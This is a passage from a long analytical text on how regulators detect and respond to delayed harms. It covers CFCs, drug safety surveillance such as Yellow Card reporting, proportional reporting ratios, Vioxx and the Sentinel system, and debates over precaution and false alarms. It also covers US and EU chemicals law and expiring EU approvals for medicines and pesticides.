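Governments agreed to the treaty's cuts before HFC-134a, which replaced CFC-12 in refrigerators and car air conditioners, reached the market in the early 1990s. The common objection that governments acted only because substitutes were available therefore explains the treaty poorly, though it explains the aerosol bans well, since butane was cheap and already on sale. DuPont had said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Its research slowed when limits looked unlikely and resumed when they looked likely, so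 regulation helped produce the substitutes.

Other conditions were unusually favourable to cutting CFCs. A few large companies made most of the world's supply, and they could hope to sell the replacements. American officials also calculated that preventing skin cancers would be worth far more than the cuts would cost. Asbestos and leaded petrol had determined defenders for much longer, partly because their producers had less to gain from a ban.

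Luck mattered too, because industry might have developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs. Bromine destroys ozone at least fifty times as effectively as chlorine, atom for atom. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, argued that bromine compounds could have caused an ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before anyone understood the chemistry.

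## Surveillance after a drug is approved

Monitoring stations detected the illegal CFC-11 because they measured the air whether or not anyone suspected a problem. Under the oldest method of monitoring medicines, by contrast, regulators learn of a harm only if someone suspects a drug caused it and reports it.

### From yellow cards to databases

Britain began collecting such reports in 1964, in response to thalidomide, according to MHRA's *Yellow Card Scheme looks to the future at 50th anniversary forum*. Derrick Dunlop, who chaired the new Committee on the Safety of Drugs, wrote to every doctor in the country asking them to report suspected reactions on yellow cards. Doctors did not have to prove that the drug had caused the reaction. A doctor with observations like those in Leslie Florence's letter about numb hands and feet could now send them to the committee. Patients have been able to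 report since 2005, and the regulator receives around 60,000 reports in an average year, according to Cave, in *The value of submitting a Yellow Card report cannot be overstated*.

The European Union's database is far larger, with nearly 17.9 million cases according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). A *signal* is information that suggests a medicine may cause a reaction and that justifies an investigation. Agency staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in 2025. An expert committee assessed the 60 signals that the agency and national regulators sent it after initial checks. Twenty-six led to changes in the product information, 12 needed only routine monitoring, and one, about elderly people who needed hospital treatment after a chikungunya vaccine, led to a full review. The other 21 were still open at the end of the year.

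The US FDA used to process about 6 million reports a year on drugs, devices, food and tobacco in seven separate databases. In March 2026 it began moving the databases into one system, which publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly.

### How a signal is calculated

A pile of reports cannot give the risk of a drug, because nobody reports the people who took it and stayed well. Regulators instead ask whether an event makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. Suppose that a database contains these reports:

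| | Liver failure | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 12 | 388 | 400 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Liver failure accounts for 3% of the reports about the new drug and 1% of the reports about other drugs. The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) is one share divided by the other:

PRR = (12 ÷ 400) / (1,000 ÷ 100,000) = 3

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) developed the method on Yellow Card data in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*. They counted a pair as a signal if it had at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared value (a measure of how unlikely the excess is to be due to chance) of at least 4. The example has a chi-squared value of about 16, so it passes easily.

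Evans and colleagues applied these rules to 15 new drugs with many reports and got 481 signals. Of these, 70% were reactions that doctors already knew about and 13% probably came from the patients' own diseases. That left about 80 that needed a closer look, which is a manageable number. The rules also detected many reactions already known to be real, which is some evidence that the method works.

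The PRR compares reports about the new drug with reports about other drugs, so a PRR of 3 does not mean that the drug triples the risk of liver failure. If 2,000 reports of liver failure arrived about one notorious older drug, the comparison share would rise to 2.9% and the PRR would fall to about 1. The signal would disappear even though the risk to patients on the new drug had not changed. Statisticians call this masking, and European regulators have studied whether the large number of reports about COVID-19 vaccines caused it.

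### How much goes unreported

Most reactions never reach a database. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries in which the median rate of under-reporting was 94%. If reporting is equally poor for every drug and event, the PRR stays the same, but more cases must occur to produce the same number of reports. At a reporting rate of 6%, about 50 people must suffer a reaction before regulators can expect three reports.

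Even severe reactions can go largely unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin peel away, is often fatal and usually caused by a drug. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, Canada's monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes over six years. The paper also describes an Australian hospital study in which staff had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions, so the rate can be much higher where people make an effort to report.

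Patients may also have trouble reporting harm. Motamedi, Degeling and Carter (2024), in *Patients' perspectives on quality and patient safety failures*, analysed submissions to an Australian inquiry into vaginal mesh, a surgical implant. Injured women often did not know they could report to the regulator. Others found that the form asked for device details they could not obtain. People who write to an inquiry are not a representative sample, but any injured patient would have faced these obstacles.

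Delay makes all of this worse. Doctors are likely to suspect a drug when a rash starts two days after the first tablet, but few will ask about a drug that the patient stopped taking ten years ago. Reports also help only if somebody acts on them. *Pharmacovigilance in perspective* says that France's regulator took years to withdraw benfluorex (Mediator), a diabetes drug that damages heart valves, despite numerous reports of severe reactions and its withdrawal in other countries. France stopped its sale in 2009, 33 years after it began.

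### Vioxx and heart attacks

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was an arthritis painkiller designed to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs. The FDA approved it in May 1999. The drug caused heart attacks, which are so common in older people that no doctor would be surprised by one.

The first strong warning came from a trial called VIGOR, published in November 2000. Merck gave 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis either 50 mg of rofecoxib a day or an older painkiller, naproxen, and followed them for a median of nine months. Rofecoxib halved the rate of serious stomach and gut problems. But 20 people on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen. (The published paper left out three of the 20.)

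Merck argued that naproxen had protected people's hearts, as aspirin does. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not rule this out. But the two groups were almost the same size, so to explain the difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin prevents. Merck could reasonably raise this explanation, but it was not reasonable to rely on it while millions of people took the drug.

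The FDA prepared two reports on rofecoxib's heart risk in February 2001. Coca and colleagues say that researchers urged the agency to ask for more safety trials, but that it required only precautions on the label. In 2004 Peter Jüni and colleagues pooled the trials in the order they finished. They found that the drug roughly doubled the risk of a heart attack, and that the evidence for this was already statistically significant by the end of 2000.

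A second Merck trial, APPROVe, settled the matter. It tested whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel, and it did have a placebo group. Of 2,586 people, 46 on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo had a heart attack, stroke or similar event. The yearly rates were 1.50 per 100 people on rofecoxib and 0.78 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004.

Most of the delay with Vioxx was probably response delay. The paper on APPROVe originally said that the extra risk became apparent only after 18 months of treatment, which made Vioxx look like a delayed harm that no short trial could have caught. In 2006 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a correction that removed this statement. The analysts had not used the statistical test that the paper described, and that test did not clearly show that the risk changed over time. VIGOR had also found an excess risk within months, though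 at twice the dose.

David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Graham told the Senate that 30–40% of these people had probably died. About 20 million Americans had taken the drug, so the estimate implies serious harm to between 1 in 140 and 1 in 230 of them. Graham's team assumed that risks measured in trials apply to ordinary patients, many of whom took the drug only briefly. Even if the true number of cases were several times smaller, it would far exceed the number of cancers DES caused.

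Both decisive findings came from trials that Merck ran for other reasons, and spontaneous reports contributed little. But the effect was large enough to find in ordinary medical records. Under the sample-size formula for common diseases, a year of data on about 3,400 users and 3,400 similar non-users would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference that APPROVe found, and insurers had records of far more users than that.

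### Searching health records: the Sentinel system

*Active surveillance* means looking for harm in records that doctors and insurers already keep, without waiting for anyone to suspect a drug. In 2007, after Vioxx, Congress told the FDA to build a system that could search the records of 100 million people by 2012. The system, called Sentinel, has been in full operation since 2016. A typical study works like this:

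1. Insurers and hospital groups keep their own records but arrange them in a common format.
2. The FDA writes a program that picks out new users of a drug, new users of an alternative, and the diagnosis codes for a suspected harm.
3. Each organisation runs the program on its own computers and sends back summary results without patients' names.
4. The FDA combines the results, with adjustments for differences such as age and other illnesses.

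Sentinel's data have sometimes contradicted the reports. Dabigatran, a blood thinner approved in 2010, soon drew many reports of serious bleeding. But a search using Sentinel's pilot version found that bleeding in the brain or gut was about twice as common among new users of warfarin, the older alternative. Doctors had known for decades that warfarin causes bleeding, so they probably reported it less often. The comparison was crude, and a later FDA study of 134,000 older patients found that dabigatran caused less bleeding in the brain than warfarin but more in the gut.

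In other cases the system supported new warnings. One study found about 1.5 extra cases of a bowel blockage per 100,000 first doses of a rotavirus vaccine, a risk far too small for most trials to detect. Olmesartan, a blood-pressure drug, can cause severe diarrhoea months or years after patients start taking it. Sentinel and Medicare data showed more diagnoses of coeliac disease, which looks similar, among people who had taken olmesartan for at least two years. The FDA added a warning in 2013, eleven years after approval, but doctors at the Mayo Clinic had already described 22 patients with the side effect.

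The FDA does not always follow Sentinel's results. A Sentinel study of the asthma drug montelukast found no increase in hospital treatment for depression or self-harm, but the agency still gave the drug its strongest warning in 2020, mainly because of case reports. The decision was defensible because insurance records capture changes in mood much less well than hospital stays.

For slow harms, the main weakness is that Americans often change insurers when they change jobs. The old insurer's record then stops, and the new insurer's record doesn't include the earlier prescriptions, so a system can cover 100 million people but follow few of them for 20 years.

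### How often new drugs turn out to have serious risks

In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, 71 of them (32%) had had at least one safety event. There were 123 events: 61 new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American label), 59 safety announcements and 3 withdrawals.

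The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. This includes the time the FDA took to notice the problem and decide what to do, and it covers only harms that came to light within about 12 years. An older study, cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, followed drugs for up to 25 years and found that only half of new boxed warnings came within seven years. Regulators may have become faster since then, but longer follow-up also captures slower harms, which raises the estimate, as it did for the latency of mesothelioma.

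Events were about twice as common among drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on early evidence for serious diseases. They were also nearly twice as common among drugs approved close to the agency's deadline. Drugs approved in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as other drugs, perhaps because the FDA approves easy cases quickly.

Newer studies find higher proportions, but they also count milder warnings. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, found a later safety action for 36 of 52 cancer drugs, at a median of 2.2 years. Only 6 received a new boxed warning, and the FDA withdrew 2 for safety reasons. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* found a safety-related change for 69% of the rare-disease drugs it studied, but a serious one for only 14.5%.

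Joseph Ross, who worked on both the 2017 study and the cancer study, took the 2017 result as a sign that the FDA takes monitoring seriously. That is fair, since a regulator who never looked for harms would find none. The number of known harms therefore depends on how hard people look. In the cancer study, 12 of the 13 drugs whose required follow-up trials included safety analyses later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39.

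### Studies that companies owe after approval

The 2007 law also let the FDA order a company to study a suspected risk after approval, by a deadline the FDA sets. The FDA can do this only if it decides that reports and active surveillance would not be enough. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* distinguishes these *requirements* from *commitments*, studies that companies agree to do voluntarily.

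Of 110 new drugs approved from 2009 to 2012, 37 reached the market with no new clinical study required or promised, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. One of the 37 was apixaban, a blood thinner that many people take for years.

Companies often finish post-approval studies late. Steven Woloshin and colleagues looked at 614 studies that the FDA had required or agreed with companies in 2009 and 2010. Five to six years later, companies had completed 54% and had not started 20%. The record for accelerated approvals is similar. In 2022, government inspectors found that 104 of 278 lacked a finished trial to confirm that the drug worked, and about a third of these had missed at least one planned completion date. Congress responded that December by letting the FDA require the trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

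Some studies are unfinished for good reason, since patients are reluctant to join a trial of a drug they can already get from their doctor. But the company also has little reason to hurry, because it can sell the drug in the meantime. Delays are hard to track in the public record. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* notes that the agency removes finished and cancelled studies from its database after a year, so researchers have to search archived copies.

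### Slow cancers and people who never took the drug

European regulators sometimes find slow harms. In 2025 their committee added blood cancers to the product information for clozapine, an antipsychotic. It was also examining whether desogestrel, a contraceptive, causes meningioma, a usually benign tumour of the membranes around the brain. Important evidence came from Finnish records for clozapine and French records for desogestrel. Both countries have national systems that follow nearly everyone for as long as they live there. Regulators can use these records to find cancers that take years of use to develop, but the clozapine warning came about half a century after doctors began prescribing the drug in the 1970s.

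Harm to someone other than the patient is even harder to detect. EMA lists another signal that was open at the end of 2025, for valproate, an epilepsy drug on sale since the 1960s. Doctors have long known that valproate can harm a child whose mother takes it during pregnancy, but the signal concerns possible harm when the father takes it before conception. A study of Danish, Norwegian and Swedish registers found disorders such as autism in about 5% of children whose fathers took valproate, compared with about 3% of those whose fathers took other epilepsy drugs. The study had weaknesses, and regulators advised precautions in 2024 without treating the link as proved. A doctor who sees a child with autism has no reason to ask what the father was taking before conception, so spontaneous reports would almost certainly never have revealed the possible link.

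Nordic registers can help show whether a drug taken in pregnancy harms the child later, because every resident has an identity number that links parents to children. They might also detect another drug like DES, though only after about twenty years. About 30,000 girls are born in Denmark each year. If 3% of their mothers took such a drug, births over three to four years would include the 3,000 exposed daughters needed for a 95% chance of at least one cancer. But Denmark's national prescription register began only in 1995, so the oldest people with recorded exposure in the womb are now 31. The register cannot yet show how any drug taken in pregnancy affects the child in middle age.

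A register of patients would not reveal a harm that spreads through the environment. For decades, for example, asthma inhalers used CFCs to propel the drug, and those CFCs caused ozone loss.

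## Comparing many past warnings: does precaution act too late or too early?

The histories of asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs suggest that governments act too late. But these products are well known because the harm was real, so their histories cannot show how often an early warning is wrong. Critics of precaution argue that false alarms are common and that caution itself causes deaths.

### Two reviews of late action

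The European Environment Agency published 14 case histories in 2001 and 20 more in 2013. For the first volume, it chose well-known hazards with enough information available to judge how governments had responded. The second volume's editors took advice from several groups, including the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of environmental health scientists.

Many of the authors had taken part in the events they described, so they knew their subjects well but were hardly neutral. Joe Farman, who found the ozone hole, wrote the chapter on CFCs and related gases, and Morris Greenberg, who helped set up the first register of mesothelioma cases, co-wrote the one on asbestos.

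*More or less precaution?*, which David Gee wrote for the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, describes a "decades-long delay" between warnings and action. This is a general impression rather than a calculated average, and the delays varied widely. By the dates in the reviews, the first asbestos warning came a century before the British ban, and the CFC warning came 13 years before the Montreal Protocol. Gee blames corporate opposition, politicians' focus on the short term, market prices that leave out the cost of the damage, and the habit of waiting for the level of proof that scientists want.

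Technical change also helps explain the delay. The European Environment Agency notes that by the time researchers confirm a harm, the technology has often changed, so people assume that today's version is safe.

Action was not always late. Gee counts the action in five of the 34 histories as precautionary, including a French ban on a boat paint that harmed shellfish. In three others, including DES, regulators acted quickly once doctors had found between four and seven people with a very rare cancer or a low sperm count.

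Gee and Greenberg quote a Dutch estimate that banning asbestos in 1965 would have spared 34,000 victims and saved 41 billion guilders of an expected 67 billion in building and compensation costs. The number of victims spared may be too high, because people first exposed before 1965 would have remained at risk for life. But the estimate stops in 2030, and a 1965 ban would also have spared nearly all later victims.

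### What a collection of disasters cannot show

Suppose that acting on a warning costs *C*, whether or not the warning is true, and prevents harm worth *H* if it is true. If a share *p* of such warnings are true, acting early pays on average when:

*p* × *H* > *C*

If the harm is ten times as large as the cost of acting, early action is worthwhile as long as more than one warning in ten is true. The case histories contain a good deal of evidence about the size of the harm and some about the cost of acting, but almost none about how often warnings are true, because the editors picked warnings that had come true.

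The Agency knew about this gap. While preparing the 2001 review, it invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution. They pointed to a booklet with about 25 cases, but nobody accepted the editors' offer to print the strongest half dozen.

A better source for *p* is a set of warnings that someone collected before knowing which were valid. The sociologist Allan Mazur took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971, which another researcher had listed in 1977, and checked them a generation later. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. If that share held generally, early action would be worthwhile whenever the harm was at least 1.7 times the cost of preventing it.

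Mazur's sample is small and includes only warnings that became public controversies. Regulators could still use one of his findings, that warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. The amount of publicity a warning received was unrelated to whether it was true.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

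Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, approached the question from the other side. They searched for cases that critics had called over-regulation and found 88, most of them in four books. For the Agency's second volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, set out the test they had used. A case counted as a false alarm only if:

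- regulators suspected a risk and took action against it, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label; and
- later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the activity did not pose that risk.

Their full list gives these totals:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
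| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have raised another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | See below |

The four false alarms have little in common. In 1971 the US government had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to return in force. In 1977 it required a cancer warning on saccharin, the sweetener that causes bladder tumours in rats. For about two decades from the late 1960s, US regulators approved few uses of irradiation to kill germs in food, although international reviews later found irradiated food safe to eat.

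The most harmful was the swine flu programme of 1976. After an outbreak among 12 soldiers, one of whom died, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the threat was clearer, but the committee never properly discussed this. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people had been vaccinated by the time officials stopped the programme because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December there were 107 reported cases, six of them fatal.

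### Is four a fair count?

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that Hansen's team called highly uncertain risks "real". He says they sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts, and statistical associations as proven causes. At least one entry supports him, since the team listed the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk even though food regulators have long allowed it and controlled trials have not found consistent reactions to it at ordinary doses.

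The second condition is also hard to meet, because showing something is harmless is much harder than showing it is harmful. Hansen and Tickner mention that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had listed just one substance as probably not causing cancer in people. The 32 undecided cases include the artificial sweetener cyclamate, which the United States banned in 1969 and Europe allows. If every undecided case were a false alarm that regulators had acted on, there would be 36 such false alarms instead of four.

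That would certainly be too high. Silicone breast implants are also on the undecided list. The FDA restricted them in 1992 because of fears about immune disease, which later research did not support. But in 2011 it reported a possible link to a rare lymphoma that usually appears years after surgery.

The first condition excludes harm caused by fear without any regulation. Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, is one of the 11 unregulated cases. Merrell, the company that had tried to sell thalidomide in the United States, withdrew Bendectin in 1983 after lawsuits claimed it caused birth defects. The evidence did not support the claims, and in 2013 the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again. American women had gone 30 years without an approved drug for morning sickness. No regulator had ordered this, so it is fair to leave Bendectin out of a count of regulatory mistakes, but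 the false warning still caused harm.

A larger omission is regulation that costs too much for the small but real harm it prevents, which is what many complaints about over-regulation are about. For example, the American ban on asbestos pipe would have cost tens of millions of dollars per life saved, but it would not count as a false alarm because asbestos is dangerous.

Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that their classification is partly subjective and invite others to repeat it. They are confident that genuine false alarms are rare, but four out of 88 can't be read as the rate at which precaution goes wrong, because the 88 are complaints rather than a sample of precautionary rules. Nobody knows how many needless rules drew no complaint.

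The study is stronger as a test of the critics' argument. The critics had every reason to choose their best examples, yet at least 28 of the 88 were probably poor ones, including acid rain, damage to the ozone layer and DES in beef.

### Patients who wait for a drug

In medicine, the main harm from caution is usually delay, which hardly appears in lists of false alarms. The economist Sam Peltzman studied the American drug law that followed thalidomide in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). The number of new drugs reaching the market fell from about 42 a year before 1962 to 16 a year afterwards. He found no sign that the share of ineffective drugs had fallen, and concluded that the law harmed patients as much as a 5–10% tax on all their drug spending.

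Some of that fall had other causes. Drug introductions had started to drop around 1960, before the law passed, and they also fell in other countries, though less steeply in Britain. Many of the missing drugs were probably minor variations on existing ones.

Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins challenged Peltzman's method in 1975. Peltzman judged a drug's value largely by whether doctors kept prescribing it, assuming they would soon abandon a drug that did not work. But doctors kept prescribing DES in pregnancy for almost two decades after a large trial found it useless, so his method would have counted much of that use as a benefit.

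The American pharmacologist William Wardell popularised the term "drug lag" for the delay. He estimated that practolol, a heart drug on sale in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. In the mid-1970s British doctors linked practolol to severe damage to the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its manufacturer withdrew it from general use. Later trials showed that related drugs save lives after a heart attack. American caution therefore protected patients from practolol but probably led to deaths by delaying the related drugs.

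The best modern evidence concerns a 1992 law that let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. In *Cost–benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster approvals saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe took no more than 56,000 years. This is good evidence that delaying approval can be deadly, but their figures could not have included a harm that takes 20 years to appear.

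The delay in approving drugs has also shrunk. Between 2001 and 2010, the FDA's first review of a new drug took a median of 303 days, compared with 366 for the European regulator (Downing et al., 2012, *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics*).

### Wildavsky on trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued more broadly that people become safer mostly by trying things, making mistakes and correcting them. He argued that a society that forbids trying anything without a guarantee against error also gives up the discoveries and wealth that would have made it safer. Even asbestos had benefits. Gee and Greenberg cite a 1919 claim that asbestos insulation could have prevented 95% of the 2,216 deaths in theatre fires during the 1870s and 1880s.

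Wildavsky is right about errors that show up quickly and can be undone. His argument is much weaker for delayed harm, because many more people are exposed before anyone can learn from the first mistake. The asbestos deaths expected in the European Union alone are more than a hundred times the number who died in those fires.

The European Environment Agency uses a similar argument to defend early action. If a warning proves false, a government can lift the restriction and has lost only some time, but if it ignores a warning that proves true, it often cannot reverse the damage. This argument is persuasive for CFCs, which stay in the atmosphere for decades, but less so for medicines, because the death of a patient waiting for a good drug is also irreversible.

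### Does strong precaution forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the precautionary principle, taken strictly, gives no guidance. If a government must prevent anything that might cause serious harm, it can neither approve a new drug, which might injure people, nor refuse it, because patients might die without it. Similarly, banning nuclear power avoids accidents but may lead countries to burn more coal. In Sunstein's view, the principle seems useful only because people notice some risks, usually the new or vivid ones, and overlook others.

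This argument succeeds against the strong version of the precautionary principle, but few laws contain that version. *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, the American Council on Science and Health publication that is the source of many of the 88 cases, takes the principle to mean that a product should not be permitted if a risk of harm cannot be ruled out. The Rio Declaration is far weaker. It says only that uncertainty is no excuse for delay, and Sunstein himself accepts versions this weak.

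The weak version has the opposite problem, because hardly anyone thinks governments should wait for certainty, and the declaration does not specify how much evidence is enough. Defenders have answered in two ways.

One answer is to set the standard of proof according to how much harm a wrong decision would do. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill suggested in 1965 that "relatively slight evidence" could justify restricting a drug for sickness in pregnancy, since little would be lost. He wanted "fair evidence" before removing a probable carcinogen from a workplace, and very strong evidence before telling the public to give up smoking or fatty food. The Agency's definition of the principle also requires "an appropriate strength" of evidence, after weighing the pros and cons of action and inaction.

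Shrader-Frechette, in *Mischaracterizing Uncertainty in Environmental-Health Sciences*, argues that avoiding false alarms makes sense in pure science, where a mistaken claim misleads other researchers but puts nobody's welfare at stake. A regulator who adopts the same standard gives the product the benefit of the doubt.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gave the other answer in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He would limit the principle to cases that meet three conditions: nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people would lose relatively little by avoiding it. CFC aerosols meet these conditions, because butane was a cheap replacement and the possible damage was global. A promising drug for a fatal disease fails the third, because patients have a great deal to gain from it. This version avoids Sunstein's paradox, but most ordinary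 decisions would need some other method.

Both answers are reasonable, and both come close to a careful comparison of costs and benefits. The remaining dispute is over who must supply the evidence when there is very little. American and European chemicals law long differed on this.

### Two laws on industrial chemicals

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left about 62,000 existing chemicals in use without requiring tests. A company had to notify EPA 90 days before producing a new chemical but did not have to provide a standard set of safety data. EPA could order tests only after showing that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that large amounts were reaching people or the environment, and it often needed test results to show this.

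Europe had also exempted the about 100,000 chemicals already on sale when it introduced testing for new ones in 1981. REACH, the EU regulation that took effect in 2007, ended that exemption under the slogan "no data, no market".

| | US law of 1976 | US law since 2016 | REACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing chemicals | Stayed in use unless EPA acted | EPA must review them in stages, with deadlines | Companies had to register them by 2018 at the latest |
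| New chemicals | Notice to EPA; production could begin if EPA did nothing | EPA must reach a decision on risk first | Registration with data before sale |
| Who supplies evidence | Mostly EPA | EPA, with wider power to order tests | The company |
| Role of cost | EPA had to choose the least burdensome adequate rule | No role in judging the risk, some in choosing the rule | Considered when restricting a chemical |

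REACH applies to chemicals that a company makes or imports in amounts of at least one tonne a year, and it requires more data for larger amounts. Regulators can also use it to classify a chemical as of very high concern because the chemical is very persistent and builds up strongly in living things, even if nobody has shown any harm. This is a fairly pure form of precaution, but CFCs would not have met these criteria because they are very persistent but do not build up in animals.

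### How the laws have worked

The American law of 1976 worked badly. *Chemical Regulation* (US Government Accountability Office, 2005) found that in almost three decades EPA had required tests of fewer than 200 of the 62,000 existing chemicals and restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals, including CFCs in aerosols. After a court rejected most of its asbestos ban in 1991, EPA stopped trying to restrict existing chemicals. *Everywhere and Forever All at Once* (Legal Planet, 2024), an essay on the very persistent chemicals called PFAS, blames a wider shift from precaution to formal risk assessment.

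The law was also stricter on new chemicals than on old ones, which gave companies a reason to keep using the old ones. The 2016 reform reduced this imbalance but did not remove it. EPA must now judge each new chemical before production starts. The Government Accountability Office found that the agency met the 90-day deadline less than 10% of the time between 2017 and 2022. Some of the chemicals it held up may have been safer than those already on sale.

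The reform produced results slowly for existing chemicals. By the end of 2024, EPA had issued final rules for five of the first ten it reviewed: asbestos and four solvents. In September 2025, it proposed to judge each use of a chemical separately instead of the chemical as a whole, which would make it easier to leave some uses unregulated. A year later, a federal court struck down the rule on one of the solvents, methylene chloride.

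REACH produced far more information, but the quality was uneven. Companies had registered about 21,500 substances by the last deadline in 2018. That year, Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment reported that about a third of the files it had checked for high-volume chemicals lacked required data. The EU later required its chemicals agency to check 20% of files, up from 5%.

Whether REACH is worth its cost depends on how much harm it prevents. Slides by Gee, published in 2015 by the British research centre CCCEP, put the cost at €2–4 billion over ten years. Cleaning up sites polluted with PCBs, a group of persistent industrial chemicals, cost about €15 billion. Preventing one similar disaster would therefore repay the cost of REACH about four to seven times.

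Gee thought this likely because about 75% of the 2,000 new chemicals that Europe had tested were classified as hazardous. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, since a substance can be classified as hazardous merely because it irritates the skin. Still, it suggests that many of the 30,000 untested chemicals he counted deserved a closer look.

Short tests limit what regulators can learn about delayed harm. Even for the chemicals made in the largest amounts, the longest repeated-dose study that REACH routinely requires lasts 90 days, about an eighth of a rat's life. Regulators can demand longer studies if earlier results look worrying. Requiring data before sale moves the burden of proof to the company, but it does not lengthen the verification horizon.

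The European Commission planned to propose a revision of REACH in 2025. Its internal review board rejected the supporting analysis that September, and the year ended without a proposal. Under the existing rules, a REACH registration has no expiry date, whereas EU approval of a pesticide ingredient usually expires.

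## The record of approvals that expire

The European Union sets end dates on its approvals of new medicines, pesticide ingredients and many medical devices. These are the existing approvals most similar to the certificates under the EU AI Act. In 2025 and 2026 the EU moved to lengthen or abolish all three time limits.

| | Medicines | Pesticide ingredients | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| What expires | The authorisation, usually only once, after 5 years | The approval, usually after 10 years and then every 15 | The certificate, every 5 years at most |
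| What the company must show | Benefits still outweigh risks | The ingredient meets today's approval criteria | The device still meets the legal requirements |
| If the review is late | The authorisation stays valid | The European Commission extends the approval | The certificate lapses, unless the EU moves the deadline |
| Planned change | No expiry by default | Longer periods or no expiry; still under negotiation | No expiry by default; proposed |

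### Medicines: from one renewal to none

To renew an authorisation, a company submits an updated file on the drug's quality, safety and effectiveness, including reports of side effects. Until 2005, companies had to do this every five years. Since then, an authorisation has usually had no end date after its first renewal. Regulators can require a second renewal if they have safety concerns.

The reform agreed in December 2025 removes the first renewal too. EU governments adopted it on 28 September 2026 (The Brussels Times, *New EU medicine rules promise access boost but raise industry tensions*, 2026), and Parliament gave final approval on 25 November (The Brussels Times, *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs*, 2026). EMA expects the new rules to apply from 2028 (*Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*).

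*New Rules on the Validity of Marketing Authorisations for Medicinal Products* (2026), a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados written before the final votes, describes two exceptions. A regulator can limit a new authorisation to five years on safety grounds, and the limit also applies when the company has not supplied complete data on whether the drug works. To renew, the company must apply at least nine months before the end date. If the regulator has not decided by that date, the authorisation stays valid until it does.

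EMA says open-ended authorisations will avoid an unnecessary administrative burden. The argument is strong for medicines, because regulators already review their safety on a separate schedule. By default, companies must submit a safety report every six months for a drug's first two years on the market, every year for the next two, and every three years after that, so regulators have normally reviewed six reports on a new drug before its five-year renewal.

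Renewals also have a poor record of catching slow harms. Picato, a skin gel later suspended over a cancer risk, stayed on sale when it came up for its five-year renewal in November 2017, because its safety study was still running. For most of the 33 years that the French diabetes drug benfluorex was on sale, the rules required a renewal every five years.

Expiry dates have been more useful for drugs that turn out not to work. The EU can approve a drug on early evidence by granting a conditional authorisation, which lasts one year and can be renewed while the company finishes its studies. It granted one in 2014 to Translarna, a treatment for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Later trials did not confirm that the drug worked, and in March 2025 the EU refused to renew the authorisation. That took more than ten years, but the annual renewals kept the drug's effectiveness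 under review.

### Pesticides: late reviews and real withdrawals

EU approval of a pesticide's active ingredient normally lasts up to 10 years at first and up to 15 after each renewal. A company seeking renewal must apply about three years before the end date and supply new data, including published research. One member state drafts an assessment, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviews it, and the Commission and member states decide whether to renew the approval. The company must show that the ingredient meets the criteria in force at the time, which may be stricter than those it met before.

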